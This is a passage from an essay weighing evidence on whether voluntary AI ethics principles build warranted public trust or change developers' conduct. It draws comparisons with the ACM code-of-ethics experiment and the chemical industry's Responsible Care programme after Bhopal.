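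These figures don't prove that the principles failed, because trust might have been lower without them. Comparing countries or industries wouldn't help much either, since organisations often write principles in response to distrust. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that citizens and officials thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. A researcher would therefore probably find the most principles where trust was lowest, even if all of the principles had raised trust a little.

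A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could describe a hiring system to three groups, show the company's principles to the second, and show the third both the principles and proof of regular government inspections. The difference in trust between the first two groups would measure the effect of the principles, and the difference between the second and third would measure the effect of enforcement. But in *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note a lack of experiments on whether AI ethics policies work. Even a good experiment might exaggerate the effect on the public, because its participants would have to read the principles, which most people probably never do.

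The survey casts doubt on one premise of trust-building texts, that people must trust AI before they will use it. Academics as well as ministers commonly hold this premise. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes trust as a driver of AI use and distrust as a barrier to it. Yet The New Times reports that 66% of people used AI regularly, far more than were willing to trust it. Some people also rely on AI more than they should. In the same report, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. Trust may matter more where people can easily refuse to use AI, as with a self-driving taxi.

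Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people encounter AI through decisions that other people's systems make about them, often without their knowledge, rather than by choosing to use it. People therefore can't assess each system or punish a bad one by refusing to use it. But they can judge AI as an institution, much as patients judge medicine. A patient trusts a stranger in a white coat because the coat stands for a system that trains doctors and disciplines bad ones.

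In this account, an institution needs recognisable symbols, norms, and people with the power to enforce those norms. Norms lose their legitimacy if people break them and go unpunished. A published list of principles provides norms and perhaps a symbol, but no enforcement. Knowles and Richards, one of whom worked at IBM, conclude that public trust requires visible regulation and documentation that outsiders can audit.

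Their argument is theoretical, and it may overestimate how much people notice about enforcement. Few patients know how a medical board works, so a convincing imitation might reassure them as much as real enforcement would, at least until a scandal exposed it.

### Software developers and a code of ethics

The most direct evidence on conduct comes from an experiment with a professional code rather than with AI principles. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

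Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online. Two resembled famous scandals. In one, the developer could write software that cheats an official test, as Volkswagen's engineers had done to hide diesel emissions. In the other, the developer could copy the employer's data to a personal drive to keep working at home.

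| Choice | Students with the code | Students without it | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that cheats the test | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |
| Copy data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. Professionals who had seen it were, if anything, slightly more willing to cheat the test (43% against 38%), though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the professionals also said ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation.

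The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the researchers compared a detailed code with a vague assurance rather than with no mention of ethics. With such small groups, they could have missed a moderate effect. On a question about collecting users' data, 28% of students with the code and 44% of those without it chose the first option, and even this gap was not statistically significant. Participants read the code once and answered hypothetical questions, whereas an employer can train staff on a code for years and dismiss those who break it. McNamara and colleagues also cite six studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no effect.

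One unplanned finding may be more useful to people who draft principles. When the researchers asked whether any situation reminded participants of a news story, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had chosen to write the cheating software, and students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it. Students who follow such news may just be more careful, but it is also plausible that engineers learn more from a real disaster than from an abstract duty. If so, drafters who cut alarming cases to keep a text reassuring may be cutting the part most likely to influence developers.

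Interviews with people who build AI suggest a similar gap between approving of ethics and practising it. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) describes a study by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies that develop AI. All the participants acknowledged that ethics was important, but said their development practices did not take it into account. Weichert and colleagues interviewed 15 American policy specialists who had trained as scientists or engineers, and found that even they had limited knowledge of the main AI frameworks. Working engineers are unlikely to know the frameworks better, though they may follow a company rule without knowing that a lawyer derived it from a set of principles.

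### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme meant to improve members' safety and environmental performance and, through that, the public's opinion of them. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how it worked and what it achieved.

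Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress and did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had not done so for poor performance.

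American law has required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, which let King and Lenox compare 3,606 chemical plants up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions differed from that estimate. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They did not find in either test that membership sped up improvement.

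Companies choose whether to join, which makes the comparison difficult. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get advice, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant is cleaner or dirtier than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, membership is the likely cause.

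Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The exact figure deserves some caution. Their earlier working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no reduction on average, and it found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size in only a few versions of the analysis. Their method also assumes that lessons learned at one plant don't make it much cheaper to clean up another. But neither paper supports the claim that Responsible Care made plants cleaner.

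King and Lenox suggest how such a programme could make matters worse. Without it, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A shared code creates what they call a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. A polluter that joins gets some of the credit the careful companies have earned, so it has less reason to improve.

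The association has required members to obtain outside certification since 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either. These findings give reason to doubt that independent audits would make AI principles effective. Auditors can check only what a code requires, so they have little to enforce if the code names no level of pollution.

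The programme did protect the industry's reputation, at least among investors. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined how share prices moved after industrial accidents. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The protection appeared when the company at fault was a member, and non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King found no evidence that memories of Bhopal had simply faded. Still, investors may have been judging the risk of lawsuits and new laws rather than how safe the plants were.

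Investors may also have been partly right to worry less. Emissions are only one part of Responsible Care, and estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership reduced accidents, though the size of the reduction varies more than fourfold with the statistical method. If those estimates are correct, the programme did better at preventing accidents, which had ruined the industry's reputation, than at reducing routine pollution. That is roughly what one would expect from a code that companies wrote to regain public confidence, because they had much more reason to prevent another Bhopal than to reduce emissions that few voters were watching.

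Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox, drawing on work by Joseph Rees, attribute its success partly to the backing of the government regulator. The institute twice gave its assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

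As with the chemical companies, the public may blame all AI developers for one company's disaster. But outsiders can measure far less about AI developers. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made chemical companies report emissions plant by plant, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. People who score AI companies' pledges still depend largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

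### Are the principles useless?

Munn argues that AI principles are useless for three reasons. They are meaningless, because words like "fairness" and "sustainability" can fit almost any product. Even the oil industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. They are isolated, because engineers learn and work in places that give ethics little attention. And they are toothless, because breaking them carries no penalty. Munn also calls them dangerous, because they divert money and talent from better remedies and give companies a reason to put off regulation.

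Defenders can answer that principles change how a profession thinks, even when they are too vague to apply directly. In medicine, for example, the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to replace the assumption that "doctor knows best". A doctor who believes in the principle explains the alternatives properly, while one who merely obeys the rule on consent may just hand over a form to sign. Rules work better among people who accept the reasons for them, so both principles and law may be needed.

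The hope that AI principles will change what developers do is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The developers in McNamara's experiment already valued ethics, but many of them still chose to cheat the test.

Principles also give employees and outside critics something to cite, as when METR measured Anthropic's progress against the company's own threshold. But people can object without them, as Google's staff did when they forced the company out of Project Maven before it had published any AI principles.

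The EU experts' guidelines had already shaped the Commission's first plan for binding duties by the time Munn's article appeared. This is the best evidence against Munn's view that such principles are useless, because it shows they can influence legislation even if they restrain developers little at first. But Australia's return to voluntary guidance shows that binding law is far from certain to follow.

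Munn's alternatives include closer attention to accuracy and auditing, but these require principles too. An auditor who tests a hiring system for bias has to decide what counts as bias, which is the same dispute that makes "fairness" so hard to define. Bietti's warning against dismissing ethics altogether applies here, because Munn's complaint that AI harms poor people and the environment is itself an ethical argument. People who refuse to make such arguments because companies abuse them will find it harder to explain what the law should forbid. Munn has a strong case against using principles as a substitute for rules, but the case against having principles at all is much weaker.

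### When acceptance is worth seeking

Trying to win acceptance for a technology can be honest. Suppose a hospital has a program that finds tumours more reliably than its radiologists do, but frightened patients refuse to let the hospital use it. Some of them will die of cancers that the program would have caught. The hospital helps them by explaining how it tested the program, how often it fails and who reviews its results. Patients who then agree have good reasons to trust the program, and this is the kind of trust O'Neill recommends.

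If the hospital has never tested the program, the same reassuring leaflet is deceptive, even if the program turns out to work well, because it leads patients to rely on evidence that doesn't exist. Drafters of AI principles usually face a harder problem than either hospital because they write about thousands of systems at once, some excellent and some dangerous. A general appeal to trust AI is bound to be wrong about many of them. Drafters can avoid this by telling readers what to check before relying on a system.

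Undeserved trust is harmful because people stop checking, as many of those in the 2025 survey already have, and because the public loses a way to apply pressure. Knowles and Richards object to treating distrust as an inconvenience, because people who distrust AI draw attention to the ways it falls short of their society's values and demand something better. New Zealand's charter began with such demands, and Responsible Care would probably not have existed without them.

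Undeserved trust can also hurt companies. If an AI developer that the public wrongly trusts causes a disaster, its more careful competitors may suffer too, as other chemical companies did after Bhopal. Careful developers therefore have a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone, and inspectors who can distinguish careful developers from careless ones before an accident happens.
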